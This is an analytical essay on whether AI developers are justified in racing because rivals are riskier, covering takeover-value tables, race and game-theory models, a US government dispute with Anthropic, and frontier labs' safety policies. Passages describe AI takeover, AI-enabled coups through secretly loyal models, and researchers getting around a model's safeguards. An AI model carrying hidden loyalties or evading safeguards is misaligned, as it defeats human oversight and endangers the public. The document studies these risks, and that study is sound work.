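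Another commenter wrote that anyone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare the average future in which people control AI with the average future in which AI is in control. A different commenter suggested comparing a future in which alignment barely succeeds with one in which it barely fails. An AI whose alignment barely failed is more likely to share some human values, so this comparison favours AI more than a comparison of averages does.

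### How the ranking depends on what one values

In the formula, every AI takeover is worth 0, even if people survive it. Without that assumption, the ranking of the two takeovers depends heavily on moral views. To use illustrative numbers again, suppose an AI takeover has a 60% chance of ending in human extinction and otherwise leaves people in a world worth 0.5. Suppose a human takeover has a 90% chance of bringing a permanent dictatorship worth 0.4 and a 10% chance of something much crueller.

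| Moral view or forecast | AI takeover | Human takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction and the cruel world are both worth 0 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Same, but an AI civilisation that replaces people is worth 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Same as the first row, but the cruel world is worth −2 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Same as the first row, but the dictatorship has an even chance of giving way to a world worth 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

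The second row is for people who think AI systems could have lives worth living. For them, an AI takeover replaces one civilisation with another, and anyone who values the new one at more than about 0.27 would prefer it to the human dictatorship. If a takeover would be as good as the rival's world, the comparative-risk argument has the strange implication that a developer should accept any risk of takeover, since letting the rival win to prevent one would gain nothing.

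The third row covers the view that some worlds are worse than extinction. One commenter wrote that human extinction could be preferable to rule by people willing to impose severe suffering. The person who had stressed the chance of recovery agreed only about something like eternal torture. To reverse the ranking in the first row, the cruel world's value has to be below −1.6 if its probability is 10%, or about −20 if its probability is 1%. People who consider such worlds bad enough can reverse the ranking with a very small probability, which makes their estimates hard to check.

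One commenter expected a dictator's cruelty to be mostly local, because few people who seek power care much about what happens in distant galaxies. Another thought this was too hopeful, because most people have opinions about how everyone else should live.

A developer who uses a low v should therefore tell the public its moral view as well as its forecast. A cruel dictatorship could also arise if the developer succeeded and somebody else then took control of what it had built.

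### Whether the developer would stay in control

So far the developer's own success has had a value of 1 by definition. That makes sense only if the developer, or someone it trusts, decides what happens afterwards. Two disputes between Anthropic and the US government in 2026 show that a company may be able to decide little of this.

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced on February 27 that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared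 it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California set aside a designation under one law, because that law covers sabotage by "an adversary" and Anthropic had acted in good faith. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under a different law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the question was what the company did, not why. They found that training a model to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating the product. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that the government could now designate any contractor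 that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

Some developers claim to be better controllers partly because of the values they train into their models. An appeals court let the Pentagon treat such training as a reason to exclude Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic kept its limits on how Claude could be used and survived, so a company can refuse to take part. But its refusal couldn't stop the military from using AI for the same purposes, because the Pentagon could replace Anthropic with other suppliers, including xAI, a Defense Department contractor since 2025. The ban was also fairly narrow, since the rest of the government could still use Claude.

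In the other dispute, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on June 12 to keep all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had launched days earlier. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Amazon researchers had gotten around Fable's safeguards by asking it to look for software flaws. Anthropic answered that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws.

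The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the company's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively in a letter, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). OpenAI, which was also launching models then, at first limited them to a small group of partners at the government's request. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

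The June order was about safety, and people who distrust AI companies may well find it reassuring. The government took the models offline within hours over a flaw whose seriousness the company disputed, though it did not take them for its own use or change their aims. If a government will do that with a product on sale to the public, it would probably not leave a company in charge of a system that could determine the outcome of a war. An American developer that says it must win to keep AI out of worse hands is therefore relying on the future conduct of the US government, whoever leads it at the time.

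### When the better controller seizes power

Amodei ranks the actors most likely to use AI for tyranny, putting the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with advanced AI second, and AI companies fourth. He notes that AI tools need so few operators that a government could use them to get around the safeguards that keep its army from turning on its citizens. His main worry about autonomous weapons is that "a handful of people" could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

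Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought examined this danger in a separate 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. They describe three ways a small group could take power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone inside a developer could give its models secret loyalties that would persist once the models were used throughout the government and the army. Or a few people could have exclusive access to superior AI abilities, such as planning and cyberattack. All three are easiest for people at or near the leading developer, so a company that gets to the front to prevent a human takeover also puts its own leaders in the best position to carry one out.

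A developer that guards its models badly may also lose control of them to thieves. One of Davidson's commenters pointed out that these would be people able and willing to rob a large company or a government. They are likely to be worse than the developer, and perhaps worse than the rival it feared.

To include these risks in the formula, let s be the value of a non-catastrophic world after this developer leads, allowing for the chance that its government, its own leaders or a thief takes control. If a rival is certain to build, the threshold is 1 − (1 − q)v/s. With q at 0.3 and v at 0.5, a developer that is sure of a good outcome (s = 1) can accept a risk of up to 65%. The limit is 56% at s = 0.8 and 42% at s = 0.6. At s = 0.5 the two worlds are equally good and the limit is 30%, the same as the rival's risk, so the developer must be safer than its rival to justify building.

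There are reasons to put s above v for an American developer. Anthropic fought the Pentagon in public, won in one court and drew a dissent in another, and a Chinese company that refused its own military on similar grounds would probably not get that far. But the protections that courts, elections and a free press provide work only as long as the government respects them. Forethought's researchers would add other protections, such as checking models for hidden loyalties, training them to refuse to help with a coup, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems. Amodei suggests that companies publicly commit not to build or stockpile military hardware in private, and not to let single individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. A developer that accepted such limits and let outsiders check its compliance would have better grounds for claiming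 a high s than one that pointed only to its good intentions.

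## What joining the race does to the race

Even a developer that is safer than its rivals, and would use its success better, can make the world more dangerous by competing. Its entry may push the others to hurry, and it may have to hurry to keep up. The comparative-risk argument assumes this effect is small. In the earlier example, a newcomer's entry stopped being worthwhile once it added about 7 percentage points to everyone's risk.

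### How enmity sets the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) presents the best-known model of the problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.3 therefore has a 70% chance of disaster.

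Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, e. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the formula for the tolerable-risk threshold, e is 1 − v.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the top team leads by 0.2. Call the leader's safety level s. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's, so winning is worth slightly less than s − 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up gives up if s(1 − e) is at least s − 0.2, which simplifies to s ≤ 0.2/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses 0.2/e. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

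| Enmity | Leader's safety level with a lead of 0.2 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The teams' skills and the size of the lead are the same in every row. Only the teams' opinion of each other changes, and this raises the chance of disaster from zero to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the runner-up's. In their model, the leader cuts corners because the runner-up dreads the leader's victory, whatever the leader thinks of the runner-up. A company that enters the race because it finds the current leader intolerable is therefore the kind of competitor that makes the leader less safe. OpenAI's founders held that opinion of Google when they entered. Countries can have the same effect on each other. When American officials say that whoever wins AI wins everything, they also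 give Beijing a reason to fear an American victory.

A low v therefore raises the risk that a developer may accept. If the developer's rivals think the same way about it, a low v also raises the risk that the race produces.

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the paper's formulas give a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. With an enmity of 0.5, the chances are 42% and 67%. Information about capabilities also raises the risk. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, take full precautions, because neither knows whether a small cut in safety would decide the race.

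The model ignores why teams invest in the race at all, according to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND. The model also doesn't let teams slow down together or leave, though leaving can be the better choice. For example, if one team leads another by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.4, so racing is worth 0.4 to it. If it withdrew, its rival would have nobody left to beat and would take full precautions. That would be worth 0.5 to the leader, which thinks the rival's world half as good as its own, so it does better by quitting. This result fails if enmity is above about 0.72, and it may fail if a third team is close behind. It also assumes that a team in no hurry can make AI completely safe, which Yudkowsky and Soares would deny.

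### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who think the race is unavoidable often call it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Others compare it to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone, and each prefers to hunt the stag only if the other will help. An agreement to stop racing would need enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides would want to break it. In a stag hunt, both would want to keep it as long as each believed the other would.

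Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do, and 0 if it alone holds back. They then change three of these payoffs, which produces a game where each country does best if neither races. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of risks such as AI takeover and nuclear war. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres, so a lead may not bring dominance. They raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because deterrence and cooperation would reduce the risks further.

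They warn that only the order of the numbers matters. Taken literally, the final numbers mean that a country should hold back as long as it thinks the other is less than two-thirds likely to race. The last step is the most doubtful, because it counts the benefits of cooperation that the two countries have not yet arranged. Without that step, racing alone and mutual restraint are both worth 3, and even a small chance that the other side races makes racing the better choice.

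The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* explains when the race becomes a stag hunt instead. If neither side builds, nothing changes. A side that builds alone either wins or causes a disaster. Once disaster is likely enough, building alone is worse than mutual restraint, and the game becomes a stag hunt. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the change comes at a 10% chance of disaster. The comparative-risk argument starts by conceding a serious chance of catastrophe, so developers who use it have less reason than most to call the race a prisoner's dilemma.

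In the post's model, the switching point doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose. That seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, but a side that fears losing more still needs much stronger assurance that the other will hold back. Suppose winning is worth 1, disaster −9 and mutual restraint 0, the chance of disaster is 20% whoever builds, and each side has an even chance of winning if both build. If losing is worth −1, a side should hold back unless it thinks the chance that the other will build is above 56%. If losing is worth −5, restraint is still possible, but the limit falls to 29%.

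The RAND report names the prisoner's dilemma in its title but models a different choice. Two countries decide at the same time whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or faster and with less care. They tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first is larger than the risk they see in haste, and cooperation becomes more stable when the risk is larger. The model assumes that exactly one of them will build AGI, which makes p equal to 1, so it can describe how carefully countries race but not whether they could both stop. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment, and concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation.

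A country can also change the game by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it may convince its opponent that racing is necessary and that an agreement is out of reach. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), they and the political scientist Matthew Rendall write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and warn the United States against provoking it. They also describe the danger of war, which r and q leave out. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless research, but a government might take that risk if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself. A race would also make any crisis over Taiwan, the source of many advanced chips, more dangerous.

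### When rivals would stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Both answers match the preferences of players in a stag hunt, who would rather cooperate if everyone else does.

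*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), builds a model from this exchange. Two firms advance their technology until each decides to stop for good. Every step forward by the leader risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, but standing still is safe. A firm earns more when its own technology is better and less when its rival's is. A firm keeps advancing as long as the percentage gain in its profits from a little more progress exceeds the added risk of disaster.

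One of the paper's examples illustrates how much risk rivalry can add. If the firms split the market evenly whatever they build, they stop when the accumulated chance of disaster is about 22%. If the firm with the better technology wins a larger share, they may not stop until it is about 78%. Both figures come from the paper's formula and its own illustrative inputs, and they assume that each firm sees at once when the other stops.

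Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that news of a stop arrives late and that each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. In one case they study, both firms would stop immediately if each could count on the other to stop. If trust is low, they race until disaster, which is certain to come. If trust is high, two rational firms almost never race forever. In between, either outcome is possible. A developer who says its rivals will go on no matter what is describing the type that never stops. If all developers believe this of one another, the race in the model ends in disaster even if none is that type.

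Faster news of a rival's decision doesn't always help. At moderate levels of trust, it can make each firm prefer to wait until it sees the other stop, so the early stop that both wanted doesn't happen. Stopping first becomes safe again only when news travels even faster.

In their next paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, and a firm's technology can advance at any speed up to 1. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. A firm's progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β.

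If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, the technology advances faster by 1 − g, and each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the rate of disaster from racing is lower than (1 − g)(α − β), both firms gain by racing and an agreement to pace won't last. If it is higher than (1 − g)α, a firm would slow down for a while even against a rival that always races, so an endless race won't last. Between these two limits, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

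With the illustrative values α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research ran at 0.75 instead of 0.5, they would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so firms could sustain pacing at lower levels of danger. The more a rival's progress hurts a firm's profits, the wider the range in which expectations decide the outcome.

Pacing lasts in the middle range because each firm knows that if it cheats, the other will race forever. That threat weakens when firms hide their best models, because a firm that races in secret builds a larger lead before its rival finds out. In much of the middle range, pacing therefore holds only if rivals find out soon enough. American developers already keep models to themselves for months. Outside evaluators with access to internal models could help rivals find out sooner if developers let them share what they see.

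These results seem to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes races more dangerous. The teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other over time, which gives them a reason not to cut corners. But the newer models have only two firms, which care only about their own profits. Firms that also cared about everyone else's losses would find pacing easier.

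### How much one more competitor adds

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competition among more than two companies. It covers the period between AI that can automate AI engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A company that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them.

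| Companies racing | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common speed rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the competition so that three companies spend half their computing power on research. Because both are inputs, the table doesn't show how dangerous the real race is. It is more useful for showing how the risk changes with the number of companies. With a starting figure of 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still cuts the risk to about 4%.

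Competition has such a large effect because each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger it adds but keeps all the benefit of finishing sooner. A company in the race accepts another month's delay only if the delay lowers the accumulated rate of disaster by at least 8.3 points, while under a common rule 0.25 points would be enough. When this rate is small, it is close to the probability of disaster.

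In this example, the third company adds 22 points of risk, about three times the most that the newcomer in the earlier example could add and still be worth having. The fourth adds 6 points and the fifth none, because everyone is already racing as fast as possible. So the claim that one more competitor makes little difference may be true for a late entrant but badly wrong for an early one. However, all the companies in the model are equally careful. A real entrant that was much safer than its rivals could cancel part of the increase.

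The model also bears on Jared Kaplan's remark that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone. If one of the three companies almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk falls by 18 percentage points, from 75% to 57%, though that is only 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. But if the prize is small compared with what the companies keep anyway, a modest slowdown by one can make the others speed up.

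### A race in the laboratory

Models assume that competitors calculate their moves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave by having 338 participants race in pairs. In each round, a participant chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Every Unsafe choice also raised the chance that the participant would suffer a setback after winning or tying the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round.

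The researchers had predicted that people facing a higher risk would be more careful, and that a person's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe about equally often.

Participants had nearly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Those who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but this effect was weaker and statistically significant in only some of the analyses. The researchers looked for these patterns after their main predictions had failed, so they need a new experiment to confirm them.

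The setback hit only the participant who took the risk. In an AI catastrophe, a careful developer would also suffer from a rival's carelessness, so it gains less from its own caution than these participants did. Even so, many of them chose Unsafe when the risk was as high as 90%. If AI developers react the same way, each one that hurries will make the others hurry too, whatever they think of the danger.

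### Copied precautions and hurried releases

Amodei's "Race to the Top" is the opposite effect, in which a careful company makes its rivals more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, it would work by making precautions slow a company down less, because safer companies attract better staff and more customers.

Competitors have adopted some safety practices after Anthropic did. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish policies of this kind. OpenAI also announced its embedded evaluators about a month after Anthropic did. Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit for the safety policies, because governments were also pressing companies for them. The British government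 had asked several companies to publish their policies before its summit in November 2023.

Competitors have also sped each other up. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within weeks Google's management declared a "code red", and in February 2023 it announced a rival chatbot, Bard. That month Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, said he wanted people to know "we made them dance". OpenAI's founders had wanted to keep Google from winning, but seven years later their product pushed Google to move faster. Google already had a chatbot in its laboratories and might have released one soon anyway, but it had chosen to hold it back. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model, Altman wrote that OpenAI would move some of its releases earlier.

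Anthropic had trained a version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but held it back, partly because it worried about speeding up the race. ChatGPT came out before Claude did and started the commercial rush anyway. This supports Anthropic's belief that one company's restraint can't hold the field back. But it also suggests that a company can build a strong model and study it for safety without releasing it, so joining the research doesn't always mean joining the commercial race.

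The precautions that spread were mostly easy to adopt, such as written policies, tests and access for evaluators. Rivals have been much slower to copy precautions that take time. After Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Altman, Hassabis and Musk all voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh, yet within about a month Altman had reportedly told his staff that OpenAI couldn't wait for the others. Gan makes the same point about the White House accord that September, which leaves each company free to choose its speed.

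Copied precautions could still matter a good deal. In Gan's model, raising every company's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the risk from 75% to about 54%. The risk would fall further if the companies didn't respond to the extra safety by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%. The 54% is almost exactly the risk with two companies and no extra safety work. So in this model, a third company that persuaded everyone to devote five times as much computing power to safety would roughly offset the danger its own entry added.

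### One mistaken entrant is enough

Each developer decides for itself whether entering the race will do more good than harm. Ord warns of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic actor decides for everyone, and that warning applies directly to this choice. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the problem, which they described for a group of people who share a goal, any one of whom can take an action that affects them all.

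Suppose that entering the race would do harm, and that five careful groups each have a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five stay out is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. So there is a 67% chance that at least one enters, even if none of them is reckless or selfish. With ten groups, that chance rises to 89%.

AI developers probably tend to make the same mistakes, because their founders have read the same arguments and often worked at the same companies. If all five groups always made the same mistake, the chance of a wrong entry would be only 20%. But then their agreement that entry is wise would be no better evidence than one group's opinion.

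Following the majority, as Fermi did in 1939, would make a wrong entry much less likely. If the five groups entered only when at least three of them thought it wise, and their errors were independent, they would enter wrongly about 6% of the time. If they couldn't consult one another, bringing the chance that at least one entered wrongly back down to 20% would require each to be cautious enough that its own chance of a wrong "yes" was about 4%. The founders of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence could have asked critics of new laboratories for their estimates and counted them equally with their own.

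A mistaken entry is also hard to reverse, because it changes whether other groups should join. Before anyone enters, a group that thinks the race is harmful has good reason to stay out. Once one group is building, p is close to 1 for all the others, and a group that still believes the race should never have started may correctly conclude that it should join.

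## How the argument works inside company safety policies

Developers usually make the comparative-risk argument in essays and interviews, which don't bind them to specifics. Anthropic has also written it into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how the company manages catastrophic risks. Since February 2026, the policy has allowed Anthropic to go ahead with dangerous models partly because rivals pose similar dangers, as long as it follows certain steps.

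### From a promise to pause to a plan that depends on rivals

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, set out levels of capability and the precautions each would need to keep absolute risk acceptable. Anthropic would pause if the precautions weren't ready before its models reached the next level. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on GovAI's blog, that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that these frameworks influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

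The promise had an exception from the start. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor's recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Anthropic widened the exception in the second version of its policy, in October 2024. Anthropic could then lower its precautions if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent precautions. In that case it would also press the US government to act.

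Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24 and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic attributes this change to a collective action problem, in which each developer's restraint helps only if the others join in. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

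The policy now has one list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and another of what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. For AI that could automate the work of a top research team, for example, the industry list includes security that would probably stop even well-funded, state-backed thieves from stealing a model. Anthropic's own list includes ambitious security research, close monitoring of its internal AI work, and published reports, but not that level of security.

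The difference between the lists is the extra risk Anthropic will accept if others don't follow. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that if safety requires everything on the industry list, then by Anthropic's own account it is unsafe for Anthropic to do less. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also used to start with strong precautions, which it could relax if competitors fell short. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

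### What Anthropic must do to use the argument

Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively low given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, keeps this wording. The rule applies when the company decides that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by a marginal risk analysis. Its next Risk Report, a document it publishes every three to six months, must then cover four additional subjects:

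1. how its models' abilities and precautions, now and in future, compare with those of competitors
2. how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
3. the benefits of keeping its models or pushing the frontier forward, including for safety research and policy
4. what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve these reports. If marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too. Anthropic created the Trust to choose some of its directors. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company, so their power to refuse is the rule's best protection against abuse.

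The first item gives evidence about whether the alternative would be less safe. The fourth is relevant to the premise that there is no better option, because a company that has never pushed for regulation can't easily say that regulation is impossible. But no item requires Anthropic to estimate how soon others would build the same thing without it, how bad a world led by them would be, or the probability of catastrophe. Nor does any item require it to name a risk it would refuse to run.

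The word "unavoidably" implies that Anthropic can't change its rivals' behaviour. But according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's own August 2026 Risk Report listed ways it speeds them up: competitors train on its models' outputs, use Claude in their own AI development and pick up its research, and its success draws investment into the field. To that extent, Anthropic causes some of the risk from other AI systems, and its marginal risk should include that share.

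The rule also depends on words that Anthropic doesn't define, such as "high" and "major". The Responsible Scaling Officer settles questions of interpretation. A company that calls the industry's risk low needs neither the comparison nor the additional approval. Anthropic had a stronger reason to understate danger under the old policy, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a pause, whereas now it leads only to more disclosure and a vote.

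### When Anthropic would still wait

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which competitors' conduct would make Anthropic more careful. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or that have probably helped double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it promises |
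|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and no competitor will have one soon | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
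| A competitor has a better precaution | The precaution is significantly better, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first promise can't lead to a long delay. If the nearest rival is three months behind, Anthropic can delay for only about three months before the promise lapses. Applying the promise also requires clear evidence about competitors' unreleased models, which competitors have strong reasons to hide.

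The second promise resembles a stag hunt. If every developer adopted it and all were careful, none could drop its precautions without breaking its promise. But each promise takes effect only once all the relevant competitors are careful, so one reckless company would release all the others, and if no company were careful, none would have to start taking precautions.

The third promise can spread cheap precautions but does little for expensive ones such as slowing down.

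In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances. In the current version of its policy, it also says it would strongly consider pausing, but this is not a commitment.

The two promises about highly capable models may soon matter. One of Anthropic's tests measures how many past problems from its own research a model can diagnose. According to Mowshowitz, an unreleased model scored 62.8% in the August report, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. In July the company clarified that progress at a constant pace doesn't cross the threshold, even if it would be far slower without AI. A model could therefore do most of Anthropic's research before either promise applied.

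### Whether Anthropic has relied on the rule

Neither of the two Risk Reports published by the autumn of 2026 seems to have invoked the argument. In the first, from February, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was "very low", a claim about absolute risk that needs no comparison with competitors. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report, with access to some unpublished material, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim.

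The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August and covered events up to July 15. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its ratings for two of four dangers, but none above "low". Its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, because models had become too capable for its best tests.

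The August report still included comparisons with competitors. Mowshowitz says it discusses both absolute and marginal risk and ends with a list of the benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier, such as setting an example, publishing information and supporting some safety laws. Anthropic concludes that continuing passes a cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz grants that several of these benefits are real, but says the company can't be objective about them.

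So the rule will apply only if Anthropic changes its rating of the risk, and there are reasons to doubt the ratings. The company retroactively raised its February rating for ordinary chemical and biological weapons after finding that a filter had been missing from some of its traffic for almost a year. The unfiltered traffic was some 133 million exchanges with about 50,000 people hired to give feedback on its models. Mowshowitz would have rated the risk from misaligned AI "medium". For new kinds of biological weapon, he reports estimates of the chance of a disaster per decade ranging from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50. With so much uncertainty, the choice between "low" and "high" is largely a judgement about how cautious to be.

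### What OpenAI and Google allow

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has a similar exception. If another developer releases a system with highly dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

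Under its rule, OpenAI must not add meaningfully to the total risk, a limit that Anthropic's rule lacks. Anthropic's procedure is more demanding, as it requires reporting on four subjects and approval from outside management.

How much OpenAI's limit restrains the company depends on the kind of danger. Suppose that three developers each have a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe, and that one drops its safeguards and its risk rises to 20%. If a second then relaxes its safeguards and its risk rises to 19%, it is still the safer of the two. If the risks are independent, its change raises the total risk of a catastrophe from 27.8% to 38.4%, which the limit should forbid. But if the danger is a terrorist who will use the least protected model, he already has a weak model, and a second adds almost nothing to the risk. The limit would then allow the change. It would also allow the first developer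 to keep its safeguards down, since it could now point to the second developer's weak model.

Google DeepMind took a looser approach in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It warned that its precautions might protect society effectively only if other developers took similar ones, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. It set no test for when this would apply and did not require an announcement. All three companies have therefore stated in writing that a competitor's weaker precautions could be a reason to do less themselves.

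### How modest shares make a large total

Suppose three developers each carry an independent 10% risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all three avoid one is 0.9³, or 72.9%, so the total risk is 27.1%. With only two developers, it would be 19%. Each developer can truthfully say that it adds only 8.1 percentage points to the risk from the other two.

The three shares add up to 24.3 points, 2.8 fewer than the total. The missing points come from cases in which at least two developers would cause a catastrophe. No developer counts these cases, because the disaster would have happened without that developer. As the individual risks grow, more goes uncounted. If each developer's risk were 50%, the total would be 87.5%, but each would add only 12.5 points, and 50 points would go uncounted.

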